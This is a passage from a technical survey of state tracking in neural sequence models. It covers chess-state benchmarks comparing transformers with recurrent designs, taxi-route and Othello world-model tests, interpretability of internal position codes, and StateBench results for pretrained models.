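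Validation loss at this level also depends on small training choices. Walker and Lyons trained each final configuration twice, with the learning rate falling to either a tenth or a hundredth of its maximum. For the largest Mamba-3, one choice gave a validation loss of 0.73 millionths and the other gave 8.3 millionths, which would have placed it behind the transformer. Choosing a model by validation loss would therefore mean relying on differences no larger than those between two runs of the same design. Walker and Lyons had also used the validation games to help select the models, but selecting between two runs can't account for gaps as wide as those in the table.

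### Less expressive updates

To test whether the form of the update matters, Walker and Lyons replaced each recurrent model with a more restricted variant. They gave SLiCE a diagonal matrix instead of blocks, replaced Mamba-3 with Mamba-2, and removed the negative eigenvalues from Gated DeltaNet. The table shows each original model's lead over its restricted variant, in percentage points, on length-matched random play.

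| Parameters | SLiCE | Mamba | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | +9.62 | +3.37 | +1.15 |
| 8 million | +22.18 | +13.20 | +8.05 |
| 18 million | +7.51 | +3.33 | +2.00 |
| 38 million | +5.34 | +3.23 | −0.15 |

On human games, the differences at the largest size shrink to 0.62, 0.11 and 0.01 points. A researcher who ran only the human test might have concluded that the form of the update hardly matters in a large model.

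The more expressive update does better in eleven of the twelve comparisons, as the theory would suggest. In the largest Gated DeltaNet, the version without negative eigenvalues is slightly better. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.25 to −0.06 points, so the choice of test games probably isn't the cause. The gap is larger for whole games, of which the version without negative eigenvalues gets 84.93% right and the version with them 82.07%.

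This exception deserves some weight because the Gated DeltaNet pair is the best controlled of the three comparisons. Its two versions have the same number of parameters and differ only in the permitted eigenvalues. Diagonal SLiCE is considerably smaller than block-diagonal SLiCE at the larger sizes, and Mamba-2 differs from Mamba-3 in more than one respect. Size doesn't fully explain the SLiCE result, though, because a block-diagonal model with 18.6 million parameters scores higher on length-matched random games (94.40%) than a diagonal one with 27.2 million (91.26%).

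Negative eigenvalues make it easy to swap two values, but chess moves rarely do that. A normal move empties one square and overwrites another. Six layers may be enough for such updates without negative eigenvalues, in which case the advantage would fade with depth. Differences between training runs could also have produced a reversal this small. A second run of each model would help distinguish these explanations.

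### Four labels out of 75

Gated DeltaNet is one of the two best models on human-length random games at every size. On full-length random games, its largest version comes last, with 61.19%. Walker and Lyons broke down the largest models' errors by type, and most of this drop comes from the two move counters. The table shows the percentage of states from full-length random games in which every label of the given kind is right.

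| Model | Board | Turn, castling, en passant | Both counters | Everything except counters | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81.25 | 97.53 | 84.85 | 81.10 | 72.93 |
| SLiCE | 84.97 | 98.34 | 84.77 | 84.64 | 73.46 |
| Mamba-3 | 92.08 | 99.26 | 86.99 | 92.01 | 81.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87.44 | 99.93 | 65.92 | 87.43 | 61.19 |

If the score excluded the four counter labels, Gated DeltaNet would move from last place to second, and the transformer would come last. All three recurrent models would then beat the transformer on full-length random games, even at the largest size.

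Accuracy by position in the game supports the same conclusion. Gated DeltaNet gets 86.80% of states right between steps 160 and 180 but only 13.23% between steps 240 and 260, where it still gets 98.60% of individual labels right. That is about 1.05 wrong labels per state, or 1.2 per state with an error, as one would expect if a single counter byte were wrong most of the time. In the same later range, Mamba-3 gets 88.26% of states right and the transformer 72.82%.

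Counting moves is the simplest part of the update rule, so these are real failures of length generalization, but they provide little evidence about whether a model has lost track of the pieces. The output format also makes them more likely, because the model has to learn each of a byte's 256 possible values as a separate class. If move number 130 was rare or absent in training, the model had little chance to learn to output it, even if its hidden state contains the right count. Between steps 500 and 520, where the fullmove number passes 250, every model has an exact-state accuracy of zero but still gets 93% to 97% of the labels right.

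Mamba-3's lead doesn't depend on the counters. It has the best board accuracy by more than four points and the best score on length-matched games, where high move numbers are rare. There is no comparable breakdown by label for the length-matched test, so it's unclear how much the counters contribute to the smaller errors there.

### Errors cluster in a few games

Exact-state accuracy averages over all positions, so it can't show whether errors are spread thinly over many games or concentrated in a few. Whole-game accuracy, which requires every state in a game to be right, helps distinguish these cases. The table shows results for the largest models on length-matched random play. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, assuming 70 states per game, the average for human games.

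| Model | Exact states | Whole games | Whole games if errors were independent | Wrong states per failed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 97.38% | 76.62% | 16% | 7.8 |
| SLiCE | 96.60% | 73.59% | 9% | 9.0 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.03% | 89.38% | 51% | 6.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 98.71% | 82.07% | 40% | 5.0 |

The transformer gets 77% of the games completely right. If each state had the same independent chance of being wrong, it would get only about 16% completely right. This estimate is rough because games vary in length, but that variation can't explain so large a gap. Errors come in runs because a misplaced piece usually stays misplaced in the next state.

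Failed games average only between five and nine wrong states, however. If the first error came at a random point in the game and was never repaired, the average would be about 35, half the game's length. Some errors may come near the end, where random positions differ most from human ones. Others may disappear when a later move captures the misplaced piece, and an error about en passant can disappear after one move. A transformer can also recover because it doesn't build on its previous answer. The published figures don't separate these causes.

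The two measures can also rank models differently. Among the 18-million-parameter models, Gated DeltaNet gets more individual states right than Mamba-3 on length-matched random play (98.06% against 97.52%) but fewer complete games (78.57% against 80.46%). Which model is better depends on whether a user needs the state to be right most of the time or needs a run without errors.

Whole-game accuracy also makes the human test somewhat more informative. At 18 million parameters, exact-state accuracy on human games lies between 99.85% and 99.94%, while whole-game accuracy on the same predictions ranges from 97.27% for SLiCE to 99.46% for Gated DeltaNet. With 10,000 games, this gap of more than two points is many times its standard error. At the largest size, whole-game accuracy still separates SLiCE, at 98.97%, from the other three models, which score between 99.60% and 99.76%.

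### Limits of the benchmark

Length-matched random play is also approaching saturation. When the models grew from 18 to 38 million parameters, the transformer's error rate on it fell from 7.5% to 2.6% and Mamba-3's from 2.5% to 1.0%. If errors shrank by the same factors at the next size, three of the four designs would score above 99%. Whole-game accuracy, now between 74% and 89%, would distinguish the models for longer. Full-length random games also leave more room for improvement, but part of that room comes from errors in the move counters.

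Walker and Lyons trained the final models with only one random seed. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test games, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. In the experiments with algebraic tasks, copies of a model that differed only in the seed sometimes had quite different error rates on new kinds of sequences. For all four designs and all three restricted variants, scores are close together on human games and further apart on random games. The ranking of two models whose scores differ by one point is much less certain than this broad pattern.

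The models are also small by 2026 standards. The largest have six layers, compared with 93 in Kimi K3.1 Pro. During training, every model also received the correct state after each move, which ordinary text would not provide.

Random play is only one way to change the source of the moves. Walker and Lyons mention several others that might reveal different weaknesses, including moves chosen by an adversary and games rich in castling, promotion or en passant captures.

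### Chess models that predict the next move

An earlier paper, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021), trained a transformer the size of GPT-2 on up to 200,000 games to continue a game instead of reporting the position. It then tested whether the model could identify where pieces stood and which moves were legal. A transformer that could attend to the whole game did better than LSTMs, whereas in Chess-World-Model the recurrent models do clearly better at small sizes. The two comparisons differ in almost every other way, including the type of recurrent model, the amount of data and the labels used in training, so the advantage of recurrent models in the newer benchmark does not hold for chess in general.

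Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 16-layer transformer on far more data, 16 million Lichess games. The model made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and classifiers trained on its activations identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy. At that rate, about one square is wrong in every four boards, so the accuracy for complete boards must have been noticeably lower.

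Karvonen also had the model play a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish. The model won 69.6% of the points from the normal starting position, but 16.7% after 20 random opening moves. Much of this drop apparently came from the model imitating the poor play in the opening, rather than from losing track of the position. A classifier labeled 99.4% of the games with random openings as games between weak players, and when Karvonen added a vector associated with strong players to the model's activations, its score in these games rose to 43.2%. Chess-World-Model avoids this problem because it tests whether a model can give the position, which has only one right answer.

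An adversary can find errors that random moves miss. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million parameters, on human, engine and random games. Models trained on the larger data sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in held-out games. The researchers then had each model play Black against opponents that made only legal moves, and recorded how often it eventually gave an invalid reply. The strongest opponent always chose the move after which the model assigned the highest probability to an illegal reply.

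| Start of the game (model trained on 16 million human games) | Random opponent | Strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 11% | 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

The model makes far more errors in positions unlike those it was trained on. Training on random games didn't solve the problem. A model trained on ten million random games made legal moves 99.86% of the time in held-out games, but the strongest opponent forced an invalid reply in 97% of attempts. The 97% overstates state-tracking failures because an invalid reply can also be a wrong prediction that the game is over, and illegal moves account for less than half of these invalid replies. Many of the models also failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in training.

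Some illegal moves may come from trouble with unusual positions rather than from losing track of them. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) gave a transformer with 270 million parameters the position itself, so it didn't need to track state. It made only legal moves in 1,000 ordinary test positions. In positions with more pieces of one type than the starting set contains, which never occurred in its training data, 97.2% of its moves were legal. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, the figure was 90.2%. A model can therefore make illegal moves even with a perfect record of the board, and a count of illegal moves mixes these errors with state-tracking failures, while a direct test of the state separates them.

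Karvonen disagrees with Balogh and Jelasity about whether such models use the board that classifiers can read from their activations. When Karvonen erased a piece from the internal board, the share of the model's moves that were legal without it rose from 41% to 92%, which suggests that the model uses this board to choose moves. Balogh and Jelasity found almost no connection between the board and the moves in their models. When one opponent induced illegal moves in the model trained on human games, about four in five of those moves were also illegal on the board that the classifier read out, so the network contained the correct information but its prediction didn't follow it. The two studies read the board from different places. Karvonen used mainly the middle and later layers, while Balogh and Jelasity used the last one, where the network may already have finished using the board.

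## Taxi routes and Othello: behavioral tests and evidence from inside the model

Karvonen studied different chess models from Balogh and Jelasity, which makes it hard to settle their disagreement over whether such models use their internal representation of the board. A similar dispute about taxi routes in Manhattan is easier to judge because both sides examined the same trained network. Vafa and colleagues tested its behavior on unusual routes and concluded that it was very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its activations and found an accurate map that the network uses. They attribute its errors to the network losing track of the taxi's position on long, rare routes.

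### Three sets of taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and dropoff points of New York taxi rides from 2014 and wrote each ride as a starting intersection, a destination, a series of compass directions and an end marker. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. The street map is the update rule, since it determines where each turn leads.

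The researchers built three data sets of directions. The first used the shortest path between the two points of each recorded ride, the second used shortest paths under randomly simulated traffic, and the third used random walks through the streets instead of the recorded rides. They trained transformers from scratch on each data set to predict the next direction, and tested them on start-destination pairs that did not occur in training.

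All three models' top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and between 96% and 99% of the complete routes they generated were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path in 97% of cases. A linear classifier could also predict the taxi's current intersection from each model's last layer with at least 91% accuracy.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues designed two further tests that cover continuations longer than a single turn. In a town with nine intersections in a three-by-three grid, joined by two-way streets, a taxi that starts in the southwest corner reaches the centre whether it drives north then east or east then north. If taxis on these two routes have the same destination, they are in the same state, and any continuation that is legal for one is legal for the other. *Compression* measures whether a model treats such pairs of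 routes alike. A pair fails if the model accepts "east, south" after one route and rejects it after the other.

*Distinction* concerns routes that lead to different states. A taxi that drives east twice ends up in the southeast corner, and from there it can go north twice or west twice. From the centre, the second move in either direction would leave the map. A single move north or west is legal from both places, so it cannot distinguish them. The two-move continuations can, and they are the Myhill–Nerode boundary from the theory of valid moves.

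- *Distinction recall* is the share of separating continuations that the model accepts from the corner and rejects from the centre. If it gets "west, west" right but accepts "north, north" from both places, its recall on these two is 50%.
- *Distinction precision* is the share of the model's own separating continuations that really separate the two places. If the model separates them by "west, west" and "north, west", its precision is 50%, because "north, west" is legal from both.

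A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The next-turn test is saturated, so it can't be used to rank these models. The random-walk model does far better than the others on the new scores, although it still fails on half of the compression pairs.

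But compression is a very strict test. For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations that the model generated after one route. The pair failed if the model rejected any turn in those continuations after the other route. If each continuation has 80 turns, the model has to accept all 2,400 turns. Rejecting one turn in 3,500 would then fail half of all pairs, assuming errors are independent. When they checked only the next turn, the random-walk model scored 100% on compression.

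The scores also depend on the 1% threshold, which Balogh and Jelasity criticize as ad hoc. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the random-walk model scores 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction measures. With one in a million, its compression rises to 0.99, but its distinction recall drops to 0.11 because it accepts almost anything. How badly the random-walk model fails therefore depends partly on the chosen threshold, but the shortest-path model has low distinction scores at every threshold.

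### Detours

A more practical test adds detours. It replaces some of a model's turns with random legal ones while the model generates a route, and the model has to find its way from wherever the taxi ends up. The table shows the share of trips that the models completed without an illegal turn.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
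| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The drop from 0.99 to 0.69 is worse than it looks because most trips probably had no detour. Trips in the shortest-path data average about 38 turns, so if each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about 68% of trips have none. The model completed 69% of trips, which suggests that it failed on nearly every trip with even one detour. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same figure, 69.2% over 1,000 trips, for a similar model trained on the same routes.

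In a harder version, each forced turn is the legal turn to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The random-walk model then completes 51% of trips when 75% of turns are forced. Random choices can be a harder test than unlikely ones, though. When Balogh and Jelasity tested a chess model trained on ten million random games, the model gave an invalid reply in 52% of attempts using the least likely legal moves, compared with 67% using random moves.

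### Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained one transformer on human championship games and another on random legal games. The training data contained only each game's list of moves. Vafa and colleagues later ran their own tests on both models.

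| | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training games | about 112,000 | 20 million |
| Illegal top predictions on held-out games | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Legal games without detours | 100% | 100% |
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games with 1% detours | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games with 10% detours | 5% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues describe the two models as similar on existing tests. They were similar in the games they played out by themselves, which were all legal, but they already differed on the held-out test, where the championship model chose an illegal move about once in 19 predictions. The new tests showed how much this difference matters, since the championship model's games stayed legal only when it chose all the moves.

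Li, Hopkins and colleagues had also looked for the board in the models' activations. At each model's best layer, nonlinear classifiers misclassified 1.7% of squares in the random-game model and 9.4% in the championship model. When the researchers edited the activations to flip a single disc on the internal board, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Memorized games can't explain this model's results either, because a model trained on games that used just three of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

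### Why random routes help

The start and destination determine the shortest path. A model trained on shortest paths never has to continue from a wrong turn, and it can predict the next turn without learning which other streets leave the intersection. Random walks eventually take every legal street and reach the same intersection by many different routes. To predict these walks well, a model has to work out where the taxi is and which turns are possible there.

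Balogh and Jelasity point out that games between good chess players contain neither illegal moves nor very bad ones, so a model trained on them has no examples from which to learn the difference. Similarly, a model trained on shortest paths may give a legal street in the wrong direction as little probability as a street that doesn't exist. The distinction test counts both as rejected, which probably lowers that model's score. The detour results avoid this problem because the experimenters choose the unusual turn and the model only has to continue from there.

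The random-walk data set was also the largest, with 91 million routes compared with 31 million and 2.9 million, but its size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model trained on shortest paths with traffic had the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk model and, over five passes through its data, trained on more tokens (8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion). Its compression score was still only 0.05.

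Training on random data does not guarantee good results, however. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games. Without pretraining on text, the models made illegal predictions 14% to 21% of the time after 200,000 random games, but only 4% to 6% of the time after a smaller number of human games. Each group was tested on held-out games of its own kind, and legal moves are harder to predict in random games because those games reach more varied positions. With the full set of random games, all seven error rates fell below 0.1%, so the test no longer separated the models. When the models had to generate two moves in a row, their error rates ranged from 2.8% to 5.5%.

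*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared random and goal-directed training on grids of 16 locations, with a million training examples for each. The locations had new names in every example, so the models had to infer the map from that example's text. One model learned to continue random walks. Another learned to read a walk that visited every location once and then give the shortest path between two of them.

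The shortest-path model scored 100% on its own task, but 0% when the walk had any other length. To find out how the models kept track of position, the researchers erased the past directions from the activations at each layer. In the random-walk model, erasing them at layer 8 or later did not affect performance on longer loops, so by that point the network had stored the position separately from the moves that led to it. The shortest-path model depended on the list of moves in all twelve layers. Further training with random walks as input improved its results on new grids but did not remove this dependence. The two models also had different tasks, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

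### A street map inside the network

Beckmann and colleagues studied the large random-walk model that Vafa and colleagues had trained. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average. This gave a direction in activation space that can serve as a code for the intersection. In layer 18, choosing the code closest to the model's activations gave the taxi's true position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

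A classifier can find information that a network doesn't use, so the researchers also edited the codes. They chose two intersections that are each one turn from the same destination but need different turns to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's code from the activations and added the second's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that would have been right at the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and adding the codes of random intersections produced this turn only 8% of the time.

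The network also contains a good but imperfect map of the streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection's code and fed in a legal turn, the code that grew most belonged to the correct next intersection 77% of the time. Linear classifiers trained on ordinary routes predicted the correct next intersection 89% of the time, even for starting intersections left out of their training.

The model finds its current position mainly from its record of earlier positions. On routes of about 30 turns, erasing this record lowered the accuracy of the position code from 99.8% to 14.8%, while keeping only the last six positions gave 91.7%. Erasing past turns had little effect on accuracy. The permutation models of Li, Guo and Andreas, by contrast, appeared to combine updates in rounds.

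Reaching a destination takes another mechanism, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. It encodes the direction of the destination and makes turns that lead there more likely. When they removed it, the model reached 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%, but more than 99% of its turns were still legal. So a model's failure to reach a destination doesn't by itself show that its map is faulty.

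### How the codes interfere

The network fits the codes for about 4,500 intersections mostly into 244 dimensions, so they overlap. Suppose that the correct code is present with strength w, and that another code lies at an angle θ to it. The wrong code then registers a strength of w cos θ even without any disturbance, and noise needs to add only

w(1 − cos θ)

to make it the stronger of the two. For an average intersection and its nearest neighbour in the code, cos θ is 0.67. When w is 430, a typical value at the start of a compression test, the safety margin is 143, nearly three times the typical noise of 51. In the most severe failures, the median of w is 171, which leaves a margin of 57.

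When the network confuses two intersections, it often still picks a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes. The record of recent positions then often restores the correct code. In the large random-walk model, the wrong code was strongest at 1.5% of steps on difficult routes, and the correct one returned within five turns about two thirds of the time. A test that checks only whether the next turn is legal misses most of these errors.

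Such a test also saturates early in training. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller random-walk model for 300,000 updates. After the first 10,000, the complete set of legal turns could already be read from the codes of 99.4% of intersections, yet the model completed only 29% of trips with frequent detours. By the end of training it completed 77%, although the legal-turn measure had not improved.

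### Long routes far from the goal

For their reconstructed map, Vafa and colleagues chose starts and destinations at random, so the two points were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in the training data. The model took an illegal turn on 8.5% of these trips. More than half of the failures occurred after at least 60 turns with at least 20 still to go. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the test, and the correct position code is unusually weak in them.

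Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the activations just before an illegal turn. They sorted almost all of the failures into four types. Clearing the noise from the position code cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type. When they instead weakened the correct code and added noise where the model had been right, it began to produce illegal turns.

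In another experiment, they added the correct intersection's code after every turn throughout each test.

| Test | Without help | With the correct code added |
|---|---|---|
| Long trips without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Trips completed with frequent detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This edit removed about two thirds of the failures on long trips, but only about a quarter of those with detours and a third of those on the compression test. A stronger or better-placed edit might have removed more. The experiment therefore supports the explanation best for long trips.

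The compression test seemed to show that the model does not detect when two routes lead to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs and found that the model's activations gave the correct shared intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. They then kept pairs of 12-turn routes fixed and changed only the destination.

| Turns to the destination | Median length of continuation | Illegal turns per 1,000 | Compression |
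|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Across all distances, the activations gave the right intersection for both routes in 419 of 420 cases. The score fell from 0.983 to 0.167 because of what happened later, during the continuations. Their greater length explains only part of the fall. They became about five times as long, but the rate of illegal turns rose about 150-fold, and from 46 turns on, the score kept falling while the length stayed the same.

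### A missing rule or a lost position

By Vafa and colleagues' definition, a model has recovered the map only if it predicts correctly after every possible history. The random-walk model does not meet this standard, and evidence from inside the network cannot change that. The reply instead challenges the claim that this behavior implies an incoherent map inside the network.

If a network has no usable state, the position should not be reliably readable from its activations, and editing a supposed position code should not change its turns in the right way. It should also make errors on short routes when the history is unfamiliar. If a network has a state but sometimes loses it, its errors should be concentrated where the signal is weak, it should often recover, and strengthening the signal should help. The random-walk model fits the second description on all of these points.

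Vafa and colleagues anticipated the objection that their model had the right map and just made occasional mistakes. They added random errors to valid routes at the model's error rate and reconstructed a map from the result, which looked much closer to the real Manhattan than the model's own map did. This control rules out independent random errors as the explanation, but not interference, which makes the model choose turns that are legal at some other intersection and can persist for several turns.

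This reply is limited, however, because the compression test showed that the activations still gave the correct position only at the point where the continuations begin. By the time of an illegal turn on the long trips, a wrong intersection's code was strongest in about 54% of cases. In another 24%, the correct code was strongest, but the codes of other intersections still influenced the choice of turn. Only the 24% fit the idea that the network has the correct state but reads it unreliably. In the 54%, the network has lost the state, although it still has most of the update rule.

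Both kinds of network give unreliable directions, but they need different fixes. A network without the rule has to learn the street map, so it needs training routes that use all the streets. A network that loses track of its position on long trips already has most of the map and may need more practice on such trips, or a code with less overlap. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding long, far-from-goal routes to the training data but did not test this.

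### The shortest-path models

The evidence for a faithful map comes almost entirely from models trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues also measured Vafa and colleagues' other two models and got very different results.

| Measure | Shortest paths | With traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections whose code is right at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the code usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
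| Next intersection read correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Trips completed with frequent detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The first row seems to contradict Vafa and colleagues, who used a classifier to read the position from the shortest-path model with 91% accuracy. Much of the disagreement comes from the method. In a separate comparison on this model, Beckmann and colleagues found the right intersection 92% of the time with a trained classifier and 54% of the time with averaged codes. But steering the model succeeded 21% of the time with the classifier's directions and 36% of the time with the averaged codes. The position is therefore present in the activations, but there is little evidence that the model uses it as a general record of where the taxi is.

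The shortest-path models do have a working goal compass, with an average steering error only a few degrees larger than the random-walk model's. The direction of the goal and partial information about the streets may be enough for ordinary trips. This would explain why one wrong turn is so damaging, but nobody has yet traced these models' errors as Beckmann and colleagues did for random walks. Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion is still a reasonable interpretation of the shortest-path models.

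### Changing the training objective

Because predicting the next turn does not force a model to keep a compact state, several researchers have changed what the model learns to predict. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a small network that predicts the transformer's next hidden vector from its current one and the next turn. This prediction has the same form as an update rule, and training on it penalizes the transformer for relying on details of the past that the current vector leaves out. They used the random-walk data to compare this method with ordinary training and with two methods that predict several future turns.

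| Training objective | Legal next turn | Compression | Trips completed with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn | 100% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several turns, predicted separately | 100% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several turns, predicted jointly | 100% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next hidden vector | 100% | 0.71 | 95% |

These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one and chose test trips that avoid planning far beyond the training distances, which should raise compression. With the original test code, Beckmann and colleagues measured compression of 0.523 for the ordinary model and 0.556 for the one that predicts hidden vectors. On trips with detours, the two models scored 77.5% and 78.5%. Predicting hidden vectors helped more with tracking position. On long trips, the wrong code was strongest at 0.24% of steps, compared with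 0.56% for the ordinary model.

Compression is a poor guide to these differences. The original large model and the smaller one trained for longer have nearly equal compression scores (0.524 and 0.523), but the large model loses the position almost three times as often. The model that predicts several turns jointly has by far the lowest compression in the table, yet it handles detours slightly better than the ordinary model. Very early in training, Beckmann and colleagues' small model scored 0.404 on compression when fewer than 2% of its long trips were free of illegal turns, which is possible because a model can score two routes the same while being wrong about both.

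A new objective has helped much less for models trained on shortest paths. Zhong and colleagues trained models to predict up to eight turns ahead while keeping the predictions close to the hidden vectors the model later produces. When two routes led to the same state, the average similarity of their hidden vectors rose from 0.69 to 0.85. Compression rose only from 0.108 to 0.143, distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285, and the share of trips completed with 1% detours rose from 69.2% to 73.3%. The model still failed on most trips that included a detour. These models probably have more need of training routes that leave the shortest path, which a new objective doesn't add.

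## Pretrained and frontier language models

The models of Othello, chess and Manhattan each learned from a known data set, so researchers could say which test examples came from the same source as the training data. For a general language model they usually can't, because its training text runs to trillions of words and most developers keep it secret. Instead, researchers use rough substitutes, counting a prompt as familiar if it is no longer than the training texts or if its wording is likely to have appeared in them. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), for example, uses standard chess notation for positions and moves because language models have almost certainly seen it in training. But a prompt can be familiar in both length and wording and still contain a sequence of updates unlike any in the training text. A prompt can also describe an easy sequence in wording that a model handles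 badly.

### One sequence at four levels

StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, changes the update rule while keeping most other features of a problem fixed. A program generates a sequence of assignments to 2 to 16 variables. Some set a variable to a constant, and the rest swap two variables using a temporary one. This is a problem at the top level of the hierarchy, general finite tracking. The program then rewrites the same sequence for each of the three easier levels.

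Suppose that a = 7, b = 4 and t = 0, and that numbers wrap around at 10. A swap of a and b becomes:

| Level | Three assignments | Result for a and b |
|---|---|---|
| General finite | t = a, a = b, b = t | 4, 7 |
| Soluble | t = t + 7, a = a + 7, b = b + 3 | 4, 7 |
| Aperiodic | t = 7, a = 4, b = 7 | 4, 7 |
| r-trivial | t = 0, a = 7, b = 4 | 7, 4 |

All four versions have the same variables and the same number of assignments in the same places. In the aperiodic version, the final value of a appears in the last line that sets a, so a model only has to find that line. In the soluble version, the model has to add up every change to a since the last constant. In the general version, a got its value from b, which may have got it from a third variable, and so on back through the sequence. No sequence has more than 64 constant assignments from the original mix, so the longest, with 64,000 assignments,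 are almost entirely swaps.

The researchers also measured *sensitivity*, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final state. Median sensitivity is 8% at the two easier levels and about 75% at the two harder ones. CruxEval, a test of code understanding, contains many programs with very low sensitivity and many with very high sensitivity. The harder levels therefore resemble a good part of ordinary code, although CruxEval's programs are not meant to be hard to track.

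### Small models trained on the task

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. The training text included the final values but no intermediate states. Because the source of the training data is known, the results at training lengths are truly in-distribution.

| Model | Two easier levels, training lengths | Two easier levels, longer | General finite, training lengths | General finite, longer |
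|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position information | learned | fails at once | not fully learned | – |
| Transformer with position information | learned | holds to about 10 times the length | not fully learned | – |
| Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues | learned | perfect | learned | fails at once |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | learned | perfect | learned | holds to about 10 times the length |

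At the two easier levels, all four models would score about equally on a test at training lengths, even though one of them fails as soon as the sequences get longer. In theory, a transformer can solve every r-trivial problem at any length, so its failure on those problems comes from the solution it learned in training. Soluble problems split the designs the same way on longer sequences, with Gated DeltaNet scoring perfectly and the transformers failing.

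General finite problems are an exception to saturation, because the in-distribution test already separates the transformers from the recurrent models. Li and colleagues' transformers learned to track five objects, but they received the correct state after every step. The in-distribution test still does not separate the two versions of Gated DeltaNet, because both learn the swaps at training lengths. They differ on longer sequences, which makes it more plausible that the largest Gated DeltaNet gained nothing from negative eigenvalues in the chess benchmark because chess seldom requires swaps.

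Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers behaved much like Gated DeltaNet alone. Among problems of the general finite kind, more sensitive ones were harder, even for models that had learned the task. Training on the least sensitive examples first made almost no difference, except for a small gain at training lengths in transformers with position information.

### Models trained on ordinary text

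The same researchers tested two language models with 7 billion parameters, the transformer Olmo 3 and its hybrid counterpart, without training them on the task. Both models learned from the same open collection of text, so the comparison of designs is unusually clean. The training lengths are also known, which makes it clear what lengths count as familiar. Most of the training used texts of at most 8,000 tokens, and a final stage extended this to 64,000. The models chose among five possible final states, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

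Both did well on r-trivial problems. On aperiodic problems they reached only about 90%, and their accuracy declined even within the 8,000 tokens of ordinary training and dropped more noticeably beyond that. On general finite problems, every pretrained model was at chance at every length. This included the hybrids, even though related small models had learned these problems when trained on them directly. Evidently, being able to express an update rule did not lead these models to learn it from ordinary text. The researchers conclude that accuracy depends most on the problem's level and length and the model's size.

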